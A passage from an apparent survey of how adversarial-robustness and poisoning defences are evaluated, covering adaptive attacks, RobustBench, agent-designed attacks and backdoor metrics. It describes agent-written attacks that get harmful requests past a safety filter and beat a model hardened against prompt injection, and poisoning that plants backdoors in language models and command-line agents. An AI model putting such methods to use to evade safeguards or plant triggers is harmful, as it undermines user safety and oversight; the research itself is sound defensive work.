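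An attack can also fail because it optimizes for the wrong goal. One defence that Tramèr and colleagues studied tries to detect attacked images by adding noise and measuring how the model's scores change. PGD tends to produce images that the model classifies with abnormally high confidence, while minimum-distance attacks produce images abnormally close to the border between two classes. The detector picks up both, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for changes that gave an image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class and kept those scores steady under noise, and the detector caught none of the resulting images.

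### Two re-evaluations of published defences

All these methods are adaptive attacks, which means the attacker designs them around a particular defence. Athalye and colleagues used them on nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand white-box attackers, but none came with a certificate. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues and a variant of it, and the attacks did not push either below its claimed accuracy.

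Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues tested thirteen newer defences from three major conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and broke all of them. Most of the developers had already run some kind of adaptive attack on their own defences, though often by reusing one that had broken an earlier defence. Tramèr and colleagues had picked defences to cover a variety of ideas, so the result does not estimate how many published defences fail, but they reported every defence they had initially selected. The developers of twelve acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the thirteenth group did not reply.

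The table shows six defences from the two studies. The budget is about 8/255 in every row except the last, where it is 0.01. The first row is for ImageNet and counts only images the model classified correctly before the attack. The other rows are for CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Why the original attack failed | Accuracy first reported | Accuracy on re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random resizing and padding | Randomness | 32.8% | 0.0% |
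| PixelDefend | Long internal loop | 46% | 9% |
| Thermometer encoding, with adversarial training | Step without a slope | 80% | 30% |
| k-Winners Take All, with adversarial training | Jagged loss | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Unstable arithmetic | 57% | under 5% |
| Ensemble diversity | Attack stopped too early | 48.4% | 0% |

Masking can weaken a model while making it look stronger. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each brightness value with a row of ones and zeros, and k-Winners Take All both did worse when combined with adversarial training than adversarial training did alone. If a defence disables the attack that generates the training images, those images barely fool the model, and it learns little from them.

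Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. AutoAttack's results on k-Winners Take All support this conclusion. Its fixed suite of four attacks left a model with this defence at 18.50% accuracy (see the table in the previous section), while the attack designed for the defence reduced accuracy to almost zero. The tailored attacks were usually simpler than the ones the defences' developers had tried. Most of the work was finding the component that mattered and choosing a suitable loss.

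### Signs that an attack has failed

An evaluator can often spot a failed attack without knowing the model's true robustness. Athalye and colleagues list several comparisons whose outcome is certain if the attacks work properly.

A one-step attack should not beat an iterative one. The iterative attack searches the same region more carefully, so if it finds fewer images that fool the model, it has probably got stuck. Similarly, a black-box attack should not beat a white-box one, because an attacker with full knowledge of the model can also run the black-box attack. Yet in the original results for thermometer encoding, the developers' white-box attack reduced accuracy to 80%, while a black-box attack using images made against a different model reduced it to 67%. A gradient attack is also not working if it finds no images that fool the model where trying 100,000 random points within the budget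 does.

Accuracy should fall to zero when the budget is unlimited, because the attacker can then replace the image with any other. The developers of the error-correcting codes defence reported nearly 40% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the previous section explained, a budget that large lets an attacker turn every image the same grey. With ten equally common classes, the model could then be right on only about 10% of images. Accuracy did fall as the budget grew, which the developers took as evidence against gradient masking. Tramèr and colleagues looked at the accuracy that remained at the largest budget, suspected that the attack was failing, and found the unstable arithmetic in the code.

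More steps should eventually stop making a difference. If accuracy falls in the doubling check described earlier, even the longer attack may not have finished. The ensemble diversity defence, which trains several networks to disagree about the wrong classes, is a clear example. Its developers ran PGD for ten steps of a tenth of the budget each, so a value could travel only half the width of the allowed range. Tramèr and colleagues strengthened the attack one change at a time:

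| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs for each image | 7% |
| A second, different attack on the remaining images | 5% |
| A few repeats of the second attack | 0% |

Going beyond 250 steps made no difference, so an evaluator who checked only the number of steps would have stopped at 10%. A levelled-off result means that this attack has reached its limit from its starting points. The second attack succeeded on the remaining images because it starts from a badly distorted image that the model already gets wrong and moves towards the original along the border between right and wrong answers.

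These signs can prove that an attack is failing, but their absence is only weak evidence that it works. Tramèr and colleagues found no clear warning sign in the published results for the noise-based detector, partly because its developers reported little besides detection rates.

Researchers have also examined the path an attack takes. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* concludes that loss curves are an unreliable guide to robustness, based on 20-step PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. Two of the networks were adversarially trained, at budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. Their average loss followed similar curves under attack, ending at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies were 8.35% and 68.24%.

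The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the two accuracies were measured at a budget of 0.2 and the loss curves at 0.1. At 0.1, the networks' robust accuracies were 72.98% and 75.26%, so similar curves are expected. The study also measured how closely the directions of successive gradients matched at the start of an attack. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average similarity was 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the network trained at 0.2. The study concludes that a robust model does not need steady gradients. That may be right, but masking also produces unsteady gradients, and the study used no attack that works without gradients. The 68.24% may therefore be too high.

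### Differences between versions of the same attack

An evaluator can choose a good attack and still run a poor version of it. Most people take their attacks from public software libraries, whose maintainers often rewrite the original code. *Evaluating the Evaluators* warns that maintainers frequently do this without checking the new version against the original. The paper also notes that the European Union's AI Act sets robustness requirements for high-risk systems, and argues that flawed tests could invalidate any certification based on those tests.

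The evidence comes from *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024), which tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine image classifiers. Each attack could make up to 2,000 passes through the model per image, and the benchmark recorded the smallest change the attack found that caused a misclassification. The ranking mentioned in the first section uses a score called "optimality", which measures how close an attack came to the best result.

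The five images from the earlier example of minimum-distance attacks show how the score works. Suppose that the smallest harmful changes found by any attack have sizes 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, an average of 0.68. The attack under test finds changes of 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.3 on the first four images and nothing on the fifth, which counts as 1.3, the largest of the best results. Its average is 0.86. The score compares how far each average lies below 1.3:

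optimality = (1.3 − 0.86) / (1.3 − 0.68) = 0.44 / 0.62 = 71%.

An attack that always matched the best result would score 100%, and one that never found a change smaller than 1.3 would score zero.

The same attack could score very differently depending on the library. On CIFAR-10, with distance measured as the sum of all changes, the original code for Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, while the version in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a widely used library, scored 26%. Cinà and colleagues traced the difference to a default setting. The library's version started from five random points and the original from one, so the library's version used up its allowed passes before trying smaller changes. The gap is less alarming than it sounds, because the extra starting points would help the attack in a test without a limit on passes. Athalye and colleagues argue that robustness claims should not rest on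 such limits, since making an attack take ten times as long does not make a defence more secure.

Library versions of an attack sometimes did better than the original code. On ImageNet, with perturbations measured by the largest change to any value, the AdvLib library's version of Auto-PGD scored 97%, while the original scored 39.1%. AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio loss by default, while the original used cross-entropy, which can saturate. Cinà and colleagues also found five programming errors in the libraries. The ones they describe made attacks crash, so users would notice them. A poor default is more dangerous because the attack runs normally but makes the model look more robust than it is.

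### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

Adaptive attacks have been scarce because they take an expert's time. If AI agents can design them, any developer could test a defence before publishing it, and any attacker could use agents to try to break it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested how close agents were to being able to do this. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within the usual limit on how much each can change. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered images is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

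The benchmark contains 24 defences rewritten as course exercises and 51 implementations from researchers' own, often messy, code. A combination of the strongest agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. The older Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke almost as many exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defences, so performance on the exercises was a poor guide to performance on real code.

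In an earlier version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) split the task into four stages and measured how far the best single agent, based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got with each of the 51 real defences. It got 31 running in a usable form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13, and a full iterative attack on 11. Much of the difficulty came from ordinary software problems, and no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. Gradient masking was also an obstacle, and the agents never found a fix when a gradient existed but didn't help the attack. The attempts cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

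Even a good attack by an agent might not count as a break in this benchmark. The adversarially trained model of Mądry and colleagues, for example, keeps just over half of its clean accuracy under AutoAttack. The scores also come from models released by mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then.

Newer agents have invented attack methods. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 33 existing attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones under a fixed computing budget. These attacks add a short string of text to a prompt to force a particular output. The agent wrote a new algorithm, tested it, studied the result and tried again, about a hundred times in a run.

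One target was a safety filter from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 harmful requests that the agent had not seen, the best existing attack got 47.5% past the filter, while the agent's best algorithms from two separate runs got 75% and 80% past it. The other target was a language model from Meta, hardened against instructions hidden in the material it reads. Even after automatic tuning, the best existing attack succeeded on 82% of 50 test cases, while the best agent-written attack succeeded on all 50. But the size of the advantage depends on the set-up. In a conference abstract of the same work, Panfilov and colleagues reported that the new attacks succeeded against the filter up to 40% of the time, and existing attacks at most 10%.

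Most of the improvement came from recombining and tuning known methods. Claude Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 0.12 with the full library, compared with 2.12 when it started with only one existing attack and internet access (lower is better). The agent developed the winning attack on Meta's model using other, unrelated models, so it is a stronger general attack rather than one designed around a particular defence. It therefore does not refute Tramèr and colleagues' view that adaptive attacks can't be automated, but it does show that the 82% from the older attacks overstated the model's robustness.

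*Claudini* argues that attacks by agents should become the minimum bar for evaluating a defence. This seems reasonable, as long as it remains a minimum, because the attacks cost little to run and a successful one is easy to verify. Defences that survive may still be breakable. In *AutoAdvExBench*, the best agents failed to break 63% of the real defences, while Tramèr and colleagues broke every defence they tried. Automated attacks can still separate defences that simpler tests rate alike. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that five defences for language-model agents kept a fixed attack's success rate close to zero, but only one of them did so against an automated adaptive attack.

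## What RobustBench measures and what its ranking leaves out

Adaptive attacks give the most trustworthy scores, but each one is different, so results from different papers are hard to compare. RobustBench instead runs the same test on every model.

Croce and colleagues built RobustBench when there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and it was often unclear which defences worked. Earlier attempts to track this had fallen short. Contests at the NeurIPS conference in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences at the time. The RobustML website relied on outsiders to attack published defences and report the results, but they did so too rarely. Croce and colleagues value adaptive attacks but point out that they take a lot of time and, by definition, cannot be standardised. They argue that a fixed set of attacks can evaluate most models accurately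 enough, as long as the benchmark excludes the kinds of defence that make fixed attacks fail.

### How a model gets its score

Each ranking has a fixed dataset, distance measure and budget. The L-infinity budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 categories, and 4/255 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 also has an L2 ranking with a budget of 0.5. Entrants must publish a paper about their method and share the trained model. The maintainers then run AutoAttack, the suite of four fixed attacks, on the model.

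The entry rules exclude three of the sources of gradient masking described in the previous section. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, and must not behave randomly. Randomness would also change the definition of robust accuracy, because a model could classify the same image correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. Croce and colleagues accept that these rules may bias the leaderboard and intend to relax them once reliable standard tests exist for the excluded defences. Until then, the leaderboard ranks models only against others that are easy to test.

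Some models that meet the rules still get inflated scores, so AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack, its only attack without gradients, lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient attacks' result. The warning was prompted by one case, the k-Winners Take All network, where Square Attack caused most of the drop in accuracy. The network's developers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, which fell to 7.40% when Square Attack ran from 30 random starts instead of one.

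Anyone may also submit a stronger attack on a listed model. The leaderboard therefore has two columns, one for accuracy under AutoAttack and one for the "best known" robust accuracy, the lowest that any attack has produced. The ranking follows the second column. The difference matters most for models that consist of an existing hardened model plus a new component, as these four entries from RobustBench show:

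| Added component | Dataset | Original model, best known | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Neural ODE | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

MeanSparse flattens small variations in a network's internal values around their average. The neural ODE is a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. Under AutoAttack, each component seemed to add between one and five points. Adaptive attacks then lowered each modified model's score below that of the model it was meant to improve. The attack on MeanSparse computed gradients as if the flattening were smooth (the BPDA method described earlier), and the attack on the neural ODE reused images made against the original model.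 The leaderboard marks the neural ODE's AutoAttack score as doubtful but none of the MeanSparse scores, so the automatic warning can't replace an adaptive attack.

In copies of the CIFAR-10 L-infinity ranking from April and May 2026, a model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) ranks first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its MeanSparse version is second, and a smaller model by Bartoldson and colleagues is third with 71.59% robust accuracy. Bunzel instead calls the MeanSparse model the most robust, because *VanillaBench* uses the AutoAttack column. In July 2026, Bunzel noted that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The record had risen almost 30 points from the 44.04% of the 2018 model by Mądry and colleagues, but then did not change for two years.

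### The missing ordinary model

Suppose a hardened model has a clean accuracy of 84%. If an ordinary model of the same design reaches 86%, hardening lowered accuracy by two points, and if it reaches 94%, by ten. Papers on defences usually compare hardened models only with each other, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost. Bunzel used published figures to compare the 186 hardened models in four of the rankings with ordinary counterparts. The table gives the average results, with gaps in clean accuracy in percentage points.

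| Ranking | Models | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Gap to an ordinary model of matching design | Gap to the best ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 20 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 3.50 | 7.71 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 98 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 7.59 | 12.01 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity | 30 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 8.52 | 17.88 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity | 38 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 17.47 | 29.47 |

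Comparing a hardened model with an ordinary model of the same design gives a better estimate of how much hardening reduces accuracy on unattacked inputs, because the best ordinary models often have stronger designs. Only two of the hardened models are more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

The matches are rough, partly because Bunzel found no published figure for the same design for 94 models and used a related one. Among exact matches, the average gaps range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. Training methods also differ. Bunzel's reference figure for one common design, WideResNet-28-10, is 96.0%, while an ordinary model of that design on RobustBench scores 94.78%. The averages also include many old models. The current leader scores only 1.1 points below that ordinary model, though it was trained on hundreds of millions of extra synthetic images, which might have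 improved an ordinary model too.

With a baseline, one can estimate when hardening pays off. The average hardened CIFAR-10 model loses 7.59 points on unaltered images and gains 53.44 points on attacked ones, if the ordinary model gets every attacked image wrong, as the one on the leaderboard does. If attackers alter a share q of all inputs, the hardened model makes fewer errors overall only when

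53.44 × q > 7.59 × (1 − q),

that is, when q is above about 12%. On CIFAR-100 the threshold is about 35%. Errors that an attacker causes usually do more harm than others, which lowers the threshold. If each does ten times as much harm, hardening pays on CIFAR-10 once attackers alter 1.4% of inputs. None of this can be worked out from robust accuracy alone.

Hardening can also make a model worse at handling ordinary disturbances. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog, an unhardened model classified 74.4% correctly, while three hardened ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for hardening, which helps on average across the benchmark's full range of blur, noise and weather effects.

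### One budget, one distance

Robust accuracy at a single budget is one point on a curve that falls as the budget grows, and two models' curves can cross. In the earlier example of minimum-distance attacks, the smallest harmful changes to five images were 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, so the model's accuracy was 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. Suppose a second model's distances on the same images are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 1.2 and 1.6. Its accuracy is 40% at both budgets, so it ranks below the first model at 0.5 and above it at 1.0.

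In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) found such crossings among 30 hardened models. They ran combinations of minimum-distance attacks on 1,000 images per model and plotted each model's accuracy across attack budgets. On CIFAR-10, at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, a model trained against L-infinity attacks kept 70.3% accuracy, while a model trained against three kinds of attack at once kept 58.9%. Their order reversed at larger budgets. On ImageNet, one model kept 54.1% accuracy and another 45.3% at the usual L-infinity budget, but the first fell behind at larger budgets.

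Scionis and colleagues rank models without choosing a budget by comparing the areas under their curves. The area equals the average distance, which is 0.68 for the first model in the five-image example and 0.72 for the second. They then divide each model's area by that of an imaginary model that matches the best real model on every image. In the example, the best distances are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.6, which average 0.80, so the two models score 85% and 90%. In the real CIFAR-10 pair, the model that trailed by more than 11 points at the usual budget scores 60.4%, and the other scores 59.5%.

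Rankings at a single budget therefore depend on the choice of budget. Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places across the range of budgets that Scionis and colleagues tested. This count probably overstates the problem, because at very small budgets the order mostly reflects clean accuracy, and at very large ones every model's accuracy is close to zero. Under L-infinity, they observed only one pair of models whose order reversed beyond the standard budget. A weakness of the area score is that it weights all budgets equally, including ones that no attacker would need or that would make the image unrecognisable.

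The choice of distance matters more. The next table gives the area-based ranks of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 models. L0 counts the changed pixels, and L1 adds up the sizes of all changes.

| Attack used in training | Rank under L0 | Rank under L1 | Rank under L2 | Rank under L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
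| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |

The model in the first row kept 66.7% accuracy at the usual L-infinity budget. Under L1 with a budget of 12, which lets an attacker switch twelve colour values between darkest and brightest, it kept 7.8%. The leaderboard doesn't show this drop because RobustBench has no L0 or L1 ranking. A real attacker can use whichever kind of change works best, and *Auto-ART* reports a 23.5-point gap between average and worst-case accuracy across several kinds of change for leading models. The low ranks in the table are more reliable than the high ones, because Scionis and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks, which gradient masking can defeat.

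### Attacked images that no longer show their class

A score of 73.71% suggests that more than a quarter of the problem remains. Bartoldson and colleagues asked in 2024 whether larger models and more data could close the gap. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million adjustable values on 5 to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss under attack to a formula of the form

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

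where N is the size of the model and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow, but E remains however large they become. The fitted curve levels off at about 90% robust accuracy, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Just reaching human-level accuracy would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of the time.

The team then examined the 2,629 attacked images that their best model got wrong. Three team members and OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled the images. The people labelled about 64% correctly, around 25 percentage points lower than their accuracy on the same images before the attack. Assuming they would have correctly labelled every image the model got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%, close to the level where the fitted curve flattens.

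Some of the attacked images no longer showed what their labels said. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so confidently. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. On 39% of those, the model and most of the raters gave the same wrong answer, because the attack had produced, for example, a recognisable picture of a different animal. The usual budget is meant to keep the correct label unchanged, but on such an image an answer that counts as an error may be the sensible one. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%.

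These corrections are rough. The raters were few, worked on the project and saw only images the model had got wrong, so removing images could only raise its score. Which images are invalid also depends on the model under attack, so the same images can't be removed from the test for every model. But the finding means that 100% is the wrong target at this budget, and that small differences near the top of the ranking may partly reflect images with no right answer. The agreement between the two estimates of 90% is weaker evidence, since one extrapolates far beyond any model yet trained and the other relies on the judgments of three people.

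### Planted images as worst-case probes

The ranking also averages over easy and hard images. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varies widely between categories, and that under L-infinity it falls especially far for deer. The planted images mentioned in the first section probe the hardest cases instead. Jung and Szyller borrowed the idea from privacy research, where auditors add unusual records called canaries to the training data and check whether the finished model reveals them. Their method has four steps:

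1. Train a reference model. For each training image, find the wrong class with the highest score and the margin by which the correct class beats it.
2. Estimate the worst-case margin as the margin minus ε times the sum of the absolute gradient values. This is the earlier formula for linear classifiers, applied to a network as if it were linear.
3. Give the images with the lowest estimates the label of that wrong class, and train the hardened model on the altered data.
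4. Take the planted images for which the model has learned the false label, and attack them with PGD to bring back the original one.

The table shows results for three adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images planted. Madry training comes from Mądry and colleagues, and MART and TRADES are later variants.

| Training method | Robust accuracy | Attack success on ordinary images | Planted images learned | Original label restored, among those learned |
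|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madry | 51.31% | 36.82% | 67.40% | 91.10% |
| MART | 52.72% | 35.49% | 80.60% | 88.59% |
| TRADES | 49.79% | 38.65% | 98.00% | 64.29% |

For the Madry model, half the usual budget was enough to restore 61.13% of the learned images. Jung and Szyller conclude that the canaries show differences between defences that robust accuracy does not show. But the differences come partly from counting only the learned images. As a share of all planted images, the attack restored about 61% for Madry, 71% for MART and 63% for TRADES. TRADES may look strongest in the last column only because it learned the false labels more firmly.

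Certified defences passed the audit, but their guarantees were much weaker for the planted images. Under randomized smoothing, the average certified radius was 0.061 for planted images and 0.449 for ordinary ones. No attack succeeded within a certified radius.

Recovery rates were also high for Madry, MART and TRADES on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, although the ImageNet models learned at most 15% of the planted images. The images have to be in the training data, so an auditor can't apply the method to a finished model from the leaderboard and has to train a new one. The result therefore describes the training method and only indirectly the model that someone will use.

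## How poisoning attacks are measured

Jung and Szyller planted canaries in the training data to learn how well a training method resists evasion. A poisoner also plants examples in the training data, but does so to control the trained model. The right way to score a poisoning attack therefore depends on what the poisoner wants the model to do.

### Three goals and their scores

Some attackers want to make a model worse at everything. To measure how well such an attack works, evaluators train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data, then calculate the drop in accuracy on unaltered test inputs. For language models, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) use perplexity instead of accuracy in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, and a rise from 10 to 10.5 is a relative increase of 5%. In their training runs, the relative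 increase was roughly C × pᵃ, where p is the poisoning rate. The fitted C and a changed with model size and training length, so a result from one model can't simply be applied to another.

Some attackers want the model to misclassify one chosen input, such as an email that has to get past a filter. A single success proves little, because that input may have been an easy case. The evaluator therefore repeats the attack on many randomly chosen targets and reports how often it succeeds.

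Measuring a backdoor attack takes two scores, one for inputs with the trigger and one for inputs without it. *SoK* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025), a review of backdoor defences, defines the attack success rate as the share of triggered inputs that activate the backdoor, and pairs it with clean accuracy, which is measured on inputs without the trigger. Evaluators should leave out test inputs that already belong to the attacker's chosen class, because otherwise a trigger that does nothing would score about 10% when there are ten equally common classes. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) adds near-trigger accuracy, the share of inputs with a similar but wrong trigger on which the model still behaves normally.

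Measuring the drop in accuracy misses both targeted attacks and backdoors. On a test set of 10,000 images, one misclassified target lowers accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. A backdoor may not lower it at all, because the test images don't contain the trigger. When Souly and colleagues put a backdoor into a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, its accuracy on eight standard benchmarks changed by at most one point. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) also reports no effect on regular test accuracy.

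In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same with agents that work by typing commands on a computer. In their most successful attack, the largest agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of triggered prompts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary requests. Poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after the first stage of training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model.

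A drop in accuracy can also have a cause other than the poison. Souly and colleagues further trained (fine-tuned) a finished Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned, and its accuracy on 100 easy science questions fell from 95% to 75%. But fine-tuning on 1,000 clean examples lowered accuracy to 50%, so the poison did not cause the drop. Measuring the poison's effect requires comparing the poisoned model with one that went through the same training on clean data.

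### The attacker's problem contains the victim's

In a poisoning attack, unlike an evasion attack, the model itself depends on what the attacker chooses. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisoned examples and θ the model's parameters. The attacker wants to

choose P to maximise score(θ(P)),

where θ(P) are the parameters that minimise the training loss on D and P together.

This is a two-level problem because the attacker can only judge a choice of P by working out what model the victim's training would produce given that choice.

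For example, a simple spam filter might give each message a suspicion score and block those above a threshold, set halfway between the average scores of the "not spam" and "spam" training messages. If the "not spam" messages score 1, 2 and 3 and the "spam" messages score 7, 8 and 9, the averages are 2 and 8, and the threshold is 5. To get a message scoring 6 through, an attacker adds one training message that scores 11 and is labeled "not spam". The "not spam" average rises to 17 / 4 = 4.25 and the threshold to 6.125, so the message passes. The filter still classifies all six original messages correctly, so its accuracy on them doesn't drop.

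Flipping a random label would not have worked. Even the most effective of the six possible flips, relabelling the message scoring 7 as "not spam", raises the threshold only to 5.875. Random flips are also a weak attack on large datasets, because they spread the wrong labels across many classes. If an attacker gives 10% of cat pictures a random wrong label from nine other classes, 90% keep the right label and each wrong class gets about 1%. "Cat" remains the most common label for cat pictures until the attacker has flipped 90% of them. A neural network may memorise some of the wrong labels and lose accuracy earlier, but the flips do not push it towards any particular mistake.

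The attack's success also depends on how the victim trains the filter. If the filter used medians instead of averages, the poisoned threshold would be 5.25 and the message would not get through. A poisoning score therefore applies to a set of poisoned examples together with a training procedure.

For a neural network, the only reliable way to find θ(P) is to train the network. An evaluator can run PGD on 1,000 images against one finished model, but testing a targeted poisoning attack on 100 targets means training 100 models. A backdoor test can use one poisoned model to classify thousands of triggered inputs, but all those results come from a single training run, and another run on the same data might learn the trigger less well. Linear regression is a rare exception, because a formula gives the trained model directly. Granziol and Flynn (2025) used this in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*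 to predict that success on triggered inputs rises steeply with the poisoned share of the data and then levels off. Their tests on image classifiers showed the same pattern.

### How optimised poisons work

Attackers who want to avoid so much retraining usually replace the two-level problem with an easier one. Feature collision, for example, uses a network f that turns an image into the list of numbers from which the last layer picks a class. Starting from a base image, such as a frog, the attacker looks for the poison x that minimises

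‖f(x) − f(target)‖² + β × ‖x − base‖².

The first term makes the network represent the poison like the target, such as a particular aeroplane image, while the second keeps the poison looking like a frog. A person checking the data would see a correctly labelled frog. When the victim trains the network to classify the poison as a frog, the network tends to classify the aeroplane as a frog too, because the two images have nearly the same representation.

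Three related attacks vary this idea:

- Convex polytope surrounds the target's representation with several poisons, so it does not need any one of them to match.
- The hidden-trigger backdoor makes poisons collide with images that carry a small patch, though the poisons themselves show no patch.
- The clean-label backdoor first runs an evasion attack on the base images, which makes their natural features less useful, and then adds a patch for the network to rely on.

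All of these attacks assume that the victim's network will resemble the one the attacker used.

### The first common benchmark

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues tested how far this assumption holds. The original papers used different networks, training methods and limits on the changes to each image. Some used only 10 to 50 trials per experiment, often with a fixed pair of classes. Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated each original set-up on CIFAR-10, then changed one part at a time. They based most results on 100 trials, each with a randomly chosen target, base class and set of base images. The table gives success rates.

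| Attack | Original set-up | Standard training | ResNet-18 network | Changes within 8/255 | Network unknown to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 51% | 4% | 7% | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 12% | 88% | 80% | 16% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 1% | 80% | 10% | 86% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 11% | 18% | 59% | 2% |

"Standard training" means stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual training algorithm for image classifiers, combined with data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. ResNet-18 is a common network design. Convex polytope already used it and the clean-label backdoor already assumed an unknown network, so those two entries repeat the original result. (For convex polytope under standard training, the main text gives 19.09% and the appendix 12%.)

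Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that models trained with SGD are much harder to poison than those trained with Adam, which was used in the original tests of the feature collision and convex polytope attacks. Their figures support this only for convex polytope. When training included augmentation, convex polytope succeeded 37% of the time under Adam and 12% under SGD, while feature collision rose from 42% to 51%, an increase small enough to be chance. Augmentation seems to account for most of the fall in feature collision's success rate from 92%.

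The targeted attacks were also sensitive to the exact picture of the target. When the evaluators flipped the target image left to right, feature collision succeeded 7% of the time and convex polytope 40%. An attacker who wants a camera to misclassify a particular car can't choose the angle of every photograph. The two attacks scored only 12 and 5 percentage points lower on the original papers' class pairs than on random pairs, a smaller effect than Schwarzschild and colleagues suggest when they write that success rates change dramatically with the choice of classes.

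Schwarzschild and colleagues then built a benchmark that tests every attack under the same conditions. Poisons must stay within 8/255 of their base images, and backdoor attacks may use any patch of 5 × 5 pixels. In the transfer setting, the victim takes a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and trains only a new last layer, using 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, of which 25 are poisons. In the other setting, the victim trains a network from scratch on 50,000 images, including 500 poisons. The results for CIFAR-10 include two newer targeted attacks, Bullseye Polytope and Witches' Brew.

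| Attack | Transfer, network known | Transfer, network unknown | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22.0% | 7.0% | 1.33% |
| Convex polytope | 33.0% | 7.0% | 0.67% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85.0% | 8.5% | 2.33% |
| Witches' Brew | – | – | 26.0% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 5.0% | 6.5% | 1.00% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 10.0% | 9.5% | 2.67% |

No poisoning attack is best in every setting. Bullseye Polytope far outperforms the other attacks when the attacker knows the network, but it is nearly useless against a network trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. On TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, it succeeded in 44% of from-scratch trials and Witches' Brew succeeded in 32%, but each attack had only 25 trials, so the difference is three successes.

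As with evasion, low attack success rates may only reflect weak attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that designing each poison against several kinds of network at once raised feature collision's success against unknown networks from 17% to 69%, using 250 poisons in the transfer setting.

### Poisoning rate or number of poisons

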